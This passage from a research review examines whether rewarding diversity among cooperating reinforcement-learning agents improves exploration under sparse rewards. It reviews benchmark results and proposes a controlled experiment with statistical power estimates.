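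More recent methods reward a team for differing from other teams or from its own past behaviour. In *Exploration via Joint Policy Diversity for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Tasks* (2023), Xu, Zhang and Huang give the team a bonus when its joint action leads somewhere sufficiently new. The bonus is larger the less likely an average of the team's earlier joint policies was to choose that action.

Suppose two robots at a fork used to go north together 70% of the time and south together 2% of the time. The robots act alike in both cases, but the bonus for going south together is proportional to log(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9, compared with at most log(1/0.70) ≈ 0.36 for going north together.

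Xu and colleagues measured exploration by training teams for a million steps with no task reward and counting the states they reached. In a task with several rooms, teams given a standard novelty bonus reached about 99,000 states. An extra bonus for the newest states raised this to 126,000, and also rewarding departures from earlier policies raised it to 146,000. Across six tasks, rewarding these departures increased the number of states reached by 3% to 32%.

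A follow-up paper, *Population-Based Diverse Exploration for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2024), trains several teams of agents and rewards each team for visiting states the others rarely visit. These teams reached 72% more states on average than a single team with a standard novelty bonus. Teams that differed only through random changes to their networks reached fewer states than the single team, so having several teams wasn't enough by itself.

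Both papers show that variety between teams can improve exploration, which is a different claim from the Cambridge group's. They also tested CDS, which does reward differences between teammates, on StarCraft battles where agents earned a reward only for defeating every enemy. CDS didn't learn to win any of these battles in either paper. A novelty bonus with no reward for differing was enough to win some of the easier ones.

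One of these battles, with six units against eight, has been tested with both frequent and rare rewards. Li and colleagues found that CDS beat the other methods in it with StarCraft's usual reward, which gives credit for damaging enemies. In the 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, CDS never learned to win the same battle when only a victory earned a reward. This is the opposite of what we would expect if diversity helped most when rewards were rare. However, CDS may have needed different settings for the rare reward, and Xu and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than CDS.

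The results also vary between tasks, so the bonus may suit some sparse tasks and not others. In football, where only a goal earned a reward, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that CDS did only slightly worse than their own method in the easier scenarios. In a StarCraft battle with sparse rewards, seven units had to spread out so that exploding enemies couldn't hit them all at once. Jiang and Lu reported that EOI learned to win this battle, while QMIX rarely won it.

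Quality-diversity methods keep an archive of high-scoring policies that behave in different ways. *Quality-Diversity for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to pairs of agents that jointly control a simulated robot. The archive sorts the pairs by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. Adding a reward for matching a chosen gait filled more of the archive. However, the robots earned rewards for moving throughout each episode, so these experiments can't show whether diversity helps agents find a rare reward.

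### A wider benchmark

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the tasks and run the competing methods, so an evaluation by a different group is valuable. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) compared 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks, with five seeds each and the same number of training steps for every algorithm on a given task.

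The most informative comparisons are between each diversity method and the algorithm it builds on. In this benchmark, CDS builds on QPLEX and EOI builds on MAA2C. HAPPO has no diversity bonus but gives each agent its own policy, while MAPPO's agents share one. Comparing these two shows the effect of separate policies only roughly, because HAPPO also updates the agents one after another.

The table shows average returns, with the more diverse method first in each pair. Higher is better, including for negative scores.

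| Task | CDS / QPLEX | EOI / MAA2C | HAPPO / MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, 3 agents | 0.00 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.64 |
| Foraging, 12×12 grid, 2 agents | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.34 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.77 |
| Foraging, 20×20 grid, 5 agents | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.57 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 4.00 / 0.61 | 6.58 / 2.25 | 1.46 / 2.91 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 27.37 / 11.73 | 12.09 / 6.87 | 24.07 / 17.10 |
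| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 4.11 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 1.38 | 9.69 / 4.14 |
| Overcooked, cramped room | 187 / 87 | 280 / 287 | 0 / 280 |
| Overcooked, separate areas | 70 / 0 | 2 / 488 | 160 / 0 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −1,926 / −652 | −3,051 / −282 | −259 / −136 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −8,068 / −5,184 | −9,221 / −547 | −585 / −494 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −809 / −767 | −1,963 / −1,190 | −1,033 / −971 |
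| Spread, 8 agents | −6,251 / −13,260 | −13,211 / −5,962 | −6,941 / −5,926 |

Whether these methods help depends on more than how rare the rewards are, since the results differed between foraging and the warehouse, which both have sparse rewards. Across the seven foraging tasks, the more diverse method did worse in 16 of 21 comparisons and tied at zero in the other five. In the warehouse, it did better in seven of nine.

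Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that EOI's emphasis on individuality can hinder close coordination. They think CDS is more consistent because its agents also share useful experience. EOI was also slower than MAA2C, with warehouse runs averaging 42 hours compared with 9.

The scores come from the best policy late in training, so they don't show when a team first found a reward. But CDS and EOI ended up collecting no food on the 8×8 grid after 10 million steps, so they either never found the reward or failed to learn from it.

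### Is it about splitting and matching?

One explanation is that diversity helps when agents need to do different things and hurts when they need to do the same thing. Warehouse robots benefit from fetching different shelves, while foraging agents often have to meet at the same item. This could also explain why EOI did well in a battle where units have to spread out.

The other tasks don't fit this explanation well. In Spread, each agent should cover a different landmark, so the agents clearly need to split up. But the more diverse method did worse in seven of nine comparisons across teams of four, five and eight agents. In Pressure Plate, an agent has to stand on a plate to hold a door open while others go through, so the agents need different roles. All three diverse methods did worse there with both team sizes.

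Spread has dense rewards, so diversity might still help agents split tasks when rewards are rare. Pressure Plate's rewards are also dense, which makes it less of an exception than it looks. Papadopoulos and colleagues list it as sparse, but returns were in the minus thousands, so agents were losing reward on many steps.

The results from Overcooked, where cooks earn sparse rewards for delivering soup and have to divide up the work, are harder to explain away. In the kitchen where each cook has a separate area, EOI earned 2 and MAA2C earned 488. CDS and HAPPO did better than their counterparts there, so the results of the three diverse methods were inconsistent even on the same task.

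Foraging isn't a pure matching task either. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it as requiring all the agents to eat the same item at once, but their stated rule requires only that the combined levels of the agents present at least equal the item's level. If a few agents are enough, a team of eight with five items to collect could benefit from splitting into groups. Amir and colleagues showed that diversity can raise the best possible reward in foraging for this reason.

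The distinction between splitting and matching still helps explain what a task requires. But it doesn't reliably predict these results, probably because the algorithms differ in many ways besides how diverse their agents are.

### How much weight can the scores bear?

Many of the averages come from runs that varied widely. For the warehouse task with four robots in the tiny layout, Papadopoulos and colleagues report 27.37 ± 6.88 for CDS and 11.73 ± 10.81 for QPLEX, and these ranges overlap. On a 9×9 foraging grid, QPLEX scored 0.60 ± 0.49 and CDS scored 0.00. QPLEX would get a score like this if three of its five runs collected all the food and two collected none. In that case, if the two methods were equally good, QPLEX would have all three successes by chance one time in 12.

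Some results may rest on even fewer runs. QPLEX's score in the cramped kitchen was 86.67 ± 122.57, which is exactly the mean and standard deviation of three runs scoring 260, 0 and 0. The paper reports five seeds and describes its ranges as 75% confidence intervals, so it isn't clear how Papadopoulos and colleagues calculated this figure.

The settings matter more. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran MAA2C and MAPPO with the default settings from an existing software library, and ran each newer method with the settings its authors recommended for difficult tasks. The library already included foraging, the warehouse and Spread, so its defaults may suit those tasks, whereas the recommended settings for CDS came from football and StarCraft. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that preliminary tests found no significant differences that would justify extensive tuning.

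CDS seems particularly likely to perform poorly with settings borrowed from another task. Li and colleagues gave its bonus a weight of between 0.01 and 0.1 in different StarCraft battles, and 0.1 in football, where a win was worth 100. The same weight could easily overwhelm the reward in foraging, where a whole episode is worth at most 1. Jiang and Lu warn that too large a bonus makes agents neglect the task, and in some larger tasks they reduced it to zero during training.

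The benchmark also tested EOI in a less favourable form. In their maze experiments, Jiang and Lu gave agents separate networks because sharing a network makes agents behave alike. In the benchmark, every algorithm except HAPPO, including EOI, used shared policies. EOI's poor scores are therefore fair evidence of how well it works off the shelf, but weaker evidence against rewarding diversity in general.

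### The problem of weak baselines

The original papers have the opposite problem. Li and colleagues tried up to 27 combinations of settings for CDS's bonus on selected tasks, then adjusted the bonus's weight for other battles. For the competing methods, they used the published code with its existing settings, which had already been tuned, but not necessarily for the same tasks. A method can look better in such a comparison just because it was tuned more.

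Small changes to a baseline can improve results as much as a new method. In the StarCraft battle that Fu and colleagues studied, adding an agent index to a shared policy's input raised its median win rate by 54 percentage points. A diversity method that beat the policy without the index by 50 points would therefore still have done worse than the policy with it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that standard methods, without special tuning, often beat newer ones that had achieved leading results in StarCraft and football. They warn that researchers may be fitting their methods to these two games. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) still uses both games, along with Pac-Men, to compare another diversity method with EOI and CDS.

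*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) later tested EOI with six seeds and again found it behind MAA2C in foraging. EOI did well in the two tiny warehouses but failed in the small one with four robots. These results match the pattern in the earlier benchmark, but the two studies share authors, so this isn't an independent replication.

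Kontogiannis and colleagues also solved two foraging tasks that the earlier benchmark had listed as open challenges. One was the 9×9 grid where CDS and EOI had scored zero, and the other was an 11×11 grid where only QMIX had scored above zero. In their method, each agent learns to infer what its teammates can see, and earns a novelty reward when its picture of the situation is new. The agents earn nothing for differing from each other. In a separate test without the novelty reward, the method failed completely.

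## Which experiments would establish the claim?

A diverse team can find a reward sooner for reasons that have little to do with its diversity. Its robots may push harder, its networks may be larger, or the researchers may have spent longer tuning it. To establish the claim, an experiment has to keep these things equal across teams and use tasks that all of them could solve. No study so far has done all of this, but a laboratory could do it with simulated robots and mostly existing code.

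### Three tasks on one map

The map can be the crossing from Pac-Men, with four corridors and four robots that pass through one another. It needs two changes. Each robot observes its own position, and the robots start at the mouths of the four corridors, in an order that the simulator shuffles every episode. The reward then defines three tasks:

- **Neutral task:** one corridor has food at its end, and the team earns 1 if any robot reaches it.
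- **Matching task:** one corridor has a crate at its end, and the team earns 1 if all four robots are there at the same moment.
- **Splitting task:** the team earns 1 if there is a robot at the end of every corridor at the same moment.

The simulator picks the corridor with the food or crate at random for each seed and keeps it there for the whole run.

One shared policy can solve each of these tasks. If the goal is in the north, "always push north" solves the first two, because a robot that reaches the end presses against the wall and stays there. "Push outwards along your own corridor" solves the splitting task.

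The neutral task is the decisive test because a team whose robots all go north already has a perfect solution, so a diverse team can't have a better one. If the diverse team still finds the food sooner, it must have searched better. The matching task also has a homogeneous solution, but differences between robots make a chance meeting less likely there. If diversity still helped on that task, the result would be surprising and would support a much more general claim. Researchers could build more tasks like these by using rewards that count only the best-scoring task. Amir and colleagues calculate that such rewards have a heterogeneity gain of zero, whether that task's score is the minimum, mean or maximum of the agents' efforts.

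To test whether rarity matters, researchers need three versions of each task, one with frequent rewards and two with rare ones. In the frequent version, robots also earn a reward for each bit of progress towards a goal. In the rare versions, the researchers set corridor lengths so that an untrained team with a shared policy succeeds on average once in 1,000 episodes in one version and once in 40,000 in the other. This makes "rare" mean the same thing in all three tasks. A run of 12 million steps contains 40,000 episodes of 300 steps, so even in the rarest version, a team that never improved would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

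Episode length can also change the result. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) shows that one algorithm performed much better on a standard task when episodes ended after 200 steps instead of 10,000. Ending an episode early helps a stuck agent by letting it start again. Here it would also penalise robots that wander, so the neutral task is worth repeating with longer episodes.

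Another version of the neutral task adds a decoy, a piece of food worth 0.1 near the start of the opposite corridor. This tests whether diversity helps a team break the habit of collecting an easy reward.

### What to measure

The main outcome is the number of environment steps before the team first earns the full reward, because this number depends mostly on how the team explores.

The second outcome is the number of steps until the team succeeds in 80% of test episodes. The difference between the two outcomes shows how quickly the team learns to repeat its success. Patel ran 200 test episodes after every 60,000 steps, enough to measure an 80% success rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 32 test episodes, a common choice, the standard error would be about 7 points. Final reward is a secondary outcome.

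Some runs will end before the team succeeds. These runs are censored, meaning researchers know only that success would have taken longer than the run lasted. Leaving them out can reverse a result. Suppose one team succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, both after 1 million steps, and another succeeds in all 10 runs after an average of 5 million. Counting only successful runs would make the first team look five times as fast. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) points out that counting each failure as a success at the final step systematically underestimates the true time.

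The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical trials, handles such runs correctly. It estimates the share of runs still without a success at time *t* as

*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ),

where the product covers every time up to *t* at which some run succeeded, *d*ᵢ is the number of runs that succeeded at that time, and *n*ᵢ is the number that were still going. Suppose one of ten runs succeeds after 1 million steps, another crashes after 2 million, and one of the remaining eight succeeds after 3 million. The estimate is then 0.9 × 7/8 = 79%. *Too much information* (2022) uses the same method for programs that solve logic problems, where researchers also have to stop some runs early.

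Two measures of coverage would help explain the times. The first is how far each robot gets from its starting point, which reflects commitment. The second is how many different cells the team visits compared with the sum of the robots' separate counts. Four robots that visit 50 cells each would cover 200 cells as a team if their routes never overlapped, but only 50 if they all took the same route. The researchers would compare teams over the same early episodes, before many teams have succeeded.

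The researchers would also measure SND throughout training to check that each team had the intended diversity. In *Structured Diversity Control* (2025), which adapts DiCo to groups of agents, the measured SND settled close to its target when the target was between 0.3 and 0.9. If agents share a network that takes an agent index as input, the researchers can measure SND by pairing the same observation with each agent's index and comparing the outputs. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) does this with labels that describe each robot's capabilities in place of the index.

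### Which teams to compare

| Team | How it works | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shared | All robots run one network | (The baseline, with an SND of 0) |
| Shared with index | The network also receives each robot's label | The team only needed a way to tell robots apart |
| Common held push | The whole team draws one random push per episode | Commitment alone is enough |
| Private held pushes | Each robot draws its own random push per episode | Commitment and chance differences are enough |
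| Random roles | Each robot draws one of four roles per episode | Having several behaviours is enough, without assigning them |
| Separate, pooled data | Each robot has a network that learns from everyone's data | A lack of data hides the benefit of separate policies |
| DiCo at three levels | DiCo holds SND at a low, medium or high value | The result depends on one lucky level |
| DiCo, then removed | SND stays high until the first success, then falls to 0 | Diversity helps only after the first success |

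A held push is a random force that a robot observes and adds to all its actions until the episode ends. It makes even a robot without memory keep to one direction. Its average size should match the average mean push in the high-diversity DiCo team, because a high SND also makes robots push harder. If the DiCo team is no faster than a team in which each robot has its own held push, commitment to a direction is enough to explain the DiCo team's success. If all the robots share the same held push, they commit to a direction but have no diversity.

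In the random-roles team, DiCo keeps the four roles as different from one another as the four robots in the high-diversity team. Two robots must be able to draw the same role. If the simulator only shuffled the roles, each role would always go to one robot, and since the robots are identical, the team would search exactly as the high-diversity team does. With independent draws, all four roles appear in only 9% of episodes. For this team, SND has to compare roles to avoid the blind spot that Büchi and colleagues found for agents that swap policies.

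The team with pooled data can use SEAC, the method of Christianos and colleagues. However, *Non-local Policy Optimization via Diversity-regularized Collaborative Exploration* (2020) argues that agents trained on the same data inevitably become identical, and adds a diversity objective to prevent this. If SND falls close to 0 in this team, we can learn little about diversity from its results.

The researchers would choose the three DiCo levels using other maps, for instance ones with three or five corridors, and then keep the levels fixed. Patel's controller is less suitable for this test because it adjusts the level during training based on the team's reward. Patel notes that this reward also changes for reasons other than diversity. There is also no reward to guide the controller before the first success.

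Patel's experiments show that DiCo can follow a moving target, as the last team requires. In a task with three goals, the controller reached about the same level whether it started from an SND of 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers would lower the last team's target gradually after the first success, because an immediate drop to 0 would delete whatever a robot had stored in its individual network, possibly including the route to the food.

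### What each explanation predicts

Each column in the next table covers the case where only one explanation is true, using the task that tests it best. The entries compare the time to first full reward with the plain shared team's.

| Team | Less duplicated search (neutral task) | Commitment (neutral task) | Escape from a habit (neutral task with decoy) | Fewer policies to search (matching task) |
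|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with index | Faster if SND rises | Same | Faster if SND rises | Slower if SND rises |
| Common held push | Slower | Faster | Same | Faster |
| Private held pushes | About the same | Faster | Faster | Same |
| Random roles | About the same | Faster | Faster | Same |
| Separate, pooled data | Faster if SND rises | Same | Same if all learn one habit | Slower if SND rises |
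| DiCo, from low to high | Faster as SND rises | Faster as pushes grow | Faster above some level | Slower as SND rises |
| DiCo, then removed | Same as high DiCo | Same as high DiCo | Same as high DiCo | Same as high DiCo |

The last team explores with four behaviours and differs from the high-diversity DiCo team only after the first success, when all its robots learn one behaviour. If diversity helps the search and sharing helps the later learning, this team should have the shortest total time on the neutral task.

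Whether high diversity helps through commitment or by reducing duplicated search, it should beat the plain shared team. To distinguish these explanations, the DiCo team can be compared with teams that use private held pushes or random roles. If commitment is the whole explanation, those teams should be as fast as the DiCo team. If duplication matters too, the DiCo team should be faster, but probably not by much, since assigning robots to different corridors in the earlier four-corridor example made the search only 1.46 times as fast.

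The DiCo team could also be slower than the team with held pushes. Its robots' preferred directions may barely change until the first reward, so if no robot starts out favouring the right corridor, the team may keep missing it. Held pushes send the robots in new directions every episode.

If the indexed team suffers from interference between updates, it should fall behind only after its first success. It would then take longer to reach an 80% success rate, especially on the splitting task.

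### Keeping the comparison fair

A Gaussian policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, depends only on its standard deviation. Researchers can therefore give every team the same fixed standard deviation, so that the robots act equally randomly but can still push in any direction.

Network size is harder to match because four separate networks have four times as many weights as one shared network of the same design. When it isn't clear how to match sizes fairly, Patterson and colleagues suggest fixing the size for one method and testing the others at several sizes. Here the shared network could have either as many weights as one robot's network or as many as all four together. Every team should also get the same number of environment steps and updates.

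Tuning also needs care. Patterson and colleagues describe a new algorithm that appeared much better than DQN, a standard method, in a simulated moon landing. But DQN had settings meant for another task, and it improved greatly once retuned. The researchers recommend testing the same number of settings for each method, then running the chosen settings on new random seeds.

New seeds matter because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve learning algorithms, retested winning programs on nine tasks. On seven of them, the new score was lower than the score used to select the program. Patel's comparison with fixed diversity has the same problem, since it uses the best of nine SND levels.

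The choice of tasks can also change which method performs best. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed published results from 14 StarCraft battles. QMIX outperformed an older method, VDN, over all 14 battles combined, but on a plausible selection of six, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster. The researchers should therefore publish their tasks, DiCo levels and main comparisons before the first run.

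### How many seeds?

Suppose one team solves a task in 50% of runs and another in 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, a two-sided test needs

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / 0.3² ≈ 39

seeds per team. Here 0.65 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error level and power. Fisher's exact test, which is safer for small samples, needs about 45.

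With six seeds per team, as in Pac-Men, even 6 successes against 2 isn't quite significant. Eight successes can fall among 12 runs in 495 ways, and 30 of these give a split at least this uneven, so *p* = 30/495 ≈ 0.06. A result of 6 against 1 would be significant, with *p* ≈ 0.015. If the true success rates were 50% and 80%, an experiment this size would detect the difference only about 3.5% of the time.

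Ten seeds per team, the default that Gorsane and colleagues recommend, are enough to detect only large effects. Ten successes out of ten against five out of ten give *p* ≈ 0.03, but nine against five give *p* ≈ 0.14. In *RLDISCOVER*, ten seeds were enough for one task, where the baseline failed in every run and the evolved program succeeded in eight. An earlier test of the same program used three seeds and happened to include two failures, which made the program look much worse.

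Making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. If the researchers plan four main comparisons and divide the 5% error level equally among them, each team of agents needs about 55 seeds.

Using the times as well as the number of successes makes better use of each run. A standard test for censored times, the log-rank test, needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)²

successful runs across the two teams, where *h* is how many times as fast one team succeeds as the other. Detecting a doubling takes about 66 successful runs. Detecting a factor of 1.46, the benefit of assigning corridors in the earlier example, takes about 217. An experiment with six seeds per team therefore has almost no chance of detecting the benefit that less duplicated search could plausibly bring.

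Showing that diversity makes no difference is harder still. If two teams each solve the task in about half of their 39 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −22 to +22 percentage points. Narrowing this to 10 points either way takes nearly 200 runs per team. Testing whether diversity helps more when rewards are rare means comparing two differences, both of them noisy, so it takes about twice as many runs per team as detecting a single difference of the same size.

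Smaller gains in average score also take more seeds to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates that when scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99.

Researchers can't safely judge from the first few runs whether they need more. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared results from 3 and 20 seeds. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, and therefore a narrow confidence interval, which the next 17 runs contradicted. Patterson and colleagues found a similar problem in a task where about 5% of runs failed badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including no such failures.

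The interquartile mean is a poor summary of results on these tasks because it can hide failed runs. Gorsane and colleagues recommend it for combining results across tasks, but it leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. If 20% of a team's runs never found the food and the rest learned perfectly, the team's interquartile mean would be a perfect score.

More test episodes can't replace more training seeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about language models: asking one trained model many test questions still tests only one training run. Likewise, the 10,000 football matches between a diverse and a homogeneous team compared only one trained team of each kind. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) is a useful precedent for measuring time to completion, and it used 100 runs for a single agent and 50 for pairs.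 But it counted the two agents in each pair as separate samples, even though they had learned together.

Researchers can reduce noise without extra runs by using the same random seeds for every team and comparing teams within each seed. With seed 7, for example, the food would be in the same corridor for every team, so an easy or difficult layout would affect both sides of the comparison.

### Which results would settle it?

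The claim would have strong support if the high-diversity DiCo team found the food sooner than the other main teams on the neutral task with the rarest reward. It would have to beat the plain shared team, the indexed team, and the teams with private held pushes and random roles. Its robots should also overlap less without each travelling further, and its lead should be greater when rewards are rare than when they are frequent.

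Other results would support narrower claims. If private held pushes worked as well as DiCo, designers would only need to make robots commit to a direction, which they can do with one shared policy. If random roles worked as well, a team would benefit from having several behaviours, but no particular robot would need its own. If diversity helped only on the splitting task, the claim would cover only tasks that reward agents for spreading out. If both teams first succeeded at the same time but the diverse team then learned faster, diversity would be helping agents learn from solutions rather than find them.

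The claim would fail on the neutral task if the diverse teams were no faster and the confidence interval ruled out any useful advantage. If diversity helped equally at every level of rarity, it would help exploration in general and have no special connection to rare rewards. If the diverse teams were slower only on the matching task, that would refute only the broad version of the claim, that diversity helps with rare rewards whatever the task.

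### What existing studies already cover

Bettini and colleagues have already tested the plain shared, indexed and DiCo teams on a splitting task in their Pac-Men experiment. Measuring the time to first success might not require new training, because they offer their raw data on request. If the data include when each piece of food disappeared, anyone could work out when each team first reached the north.

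The code that Christianos and colleagues released implements both a plain team with one shared policy and a team with separate policies trained on pooled data. Their predator task could serve as a matching task, but the comparison would need a team reward and many more seeds.

The version of Tag by Amir and colleagues in which any catch earns the reward comes closest to the decisive test, but it would need controlled SND levels and a record of each team's first catch. Patel compared nine fixed SND levels with a changing one. One task had robots balance a ball on a platform, where an SND of 0 works best. Unconstrained teams became more diverse on that task as their reward fell, and their performance collapsed with the heaviest ball. These results are about reward and episode length, so they don't show how diversity affects the search.

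None of these studies compares DiCo with held pushes of the same strength or with random roles. A laboratory could start by running five teams on the neutral task with the rarest reward: one with held pushes, one with random roles, the high-diversity DiCo team, the plain shared team and the indexed team. With 55 seeds each, that makes 275 runs. In the benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues, MAPPO took about 2 hours for 10 million steps of foraging. At that speed, the 275 runs would take about 660 hours of computing. Bettini and colleagues estimate that their 2024 study used about 7,000 hours, most of it on football.
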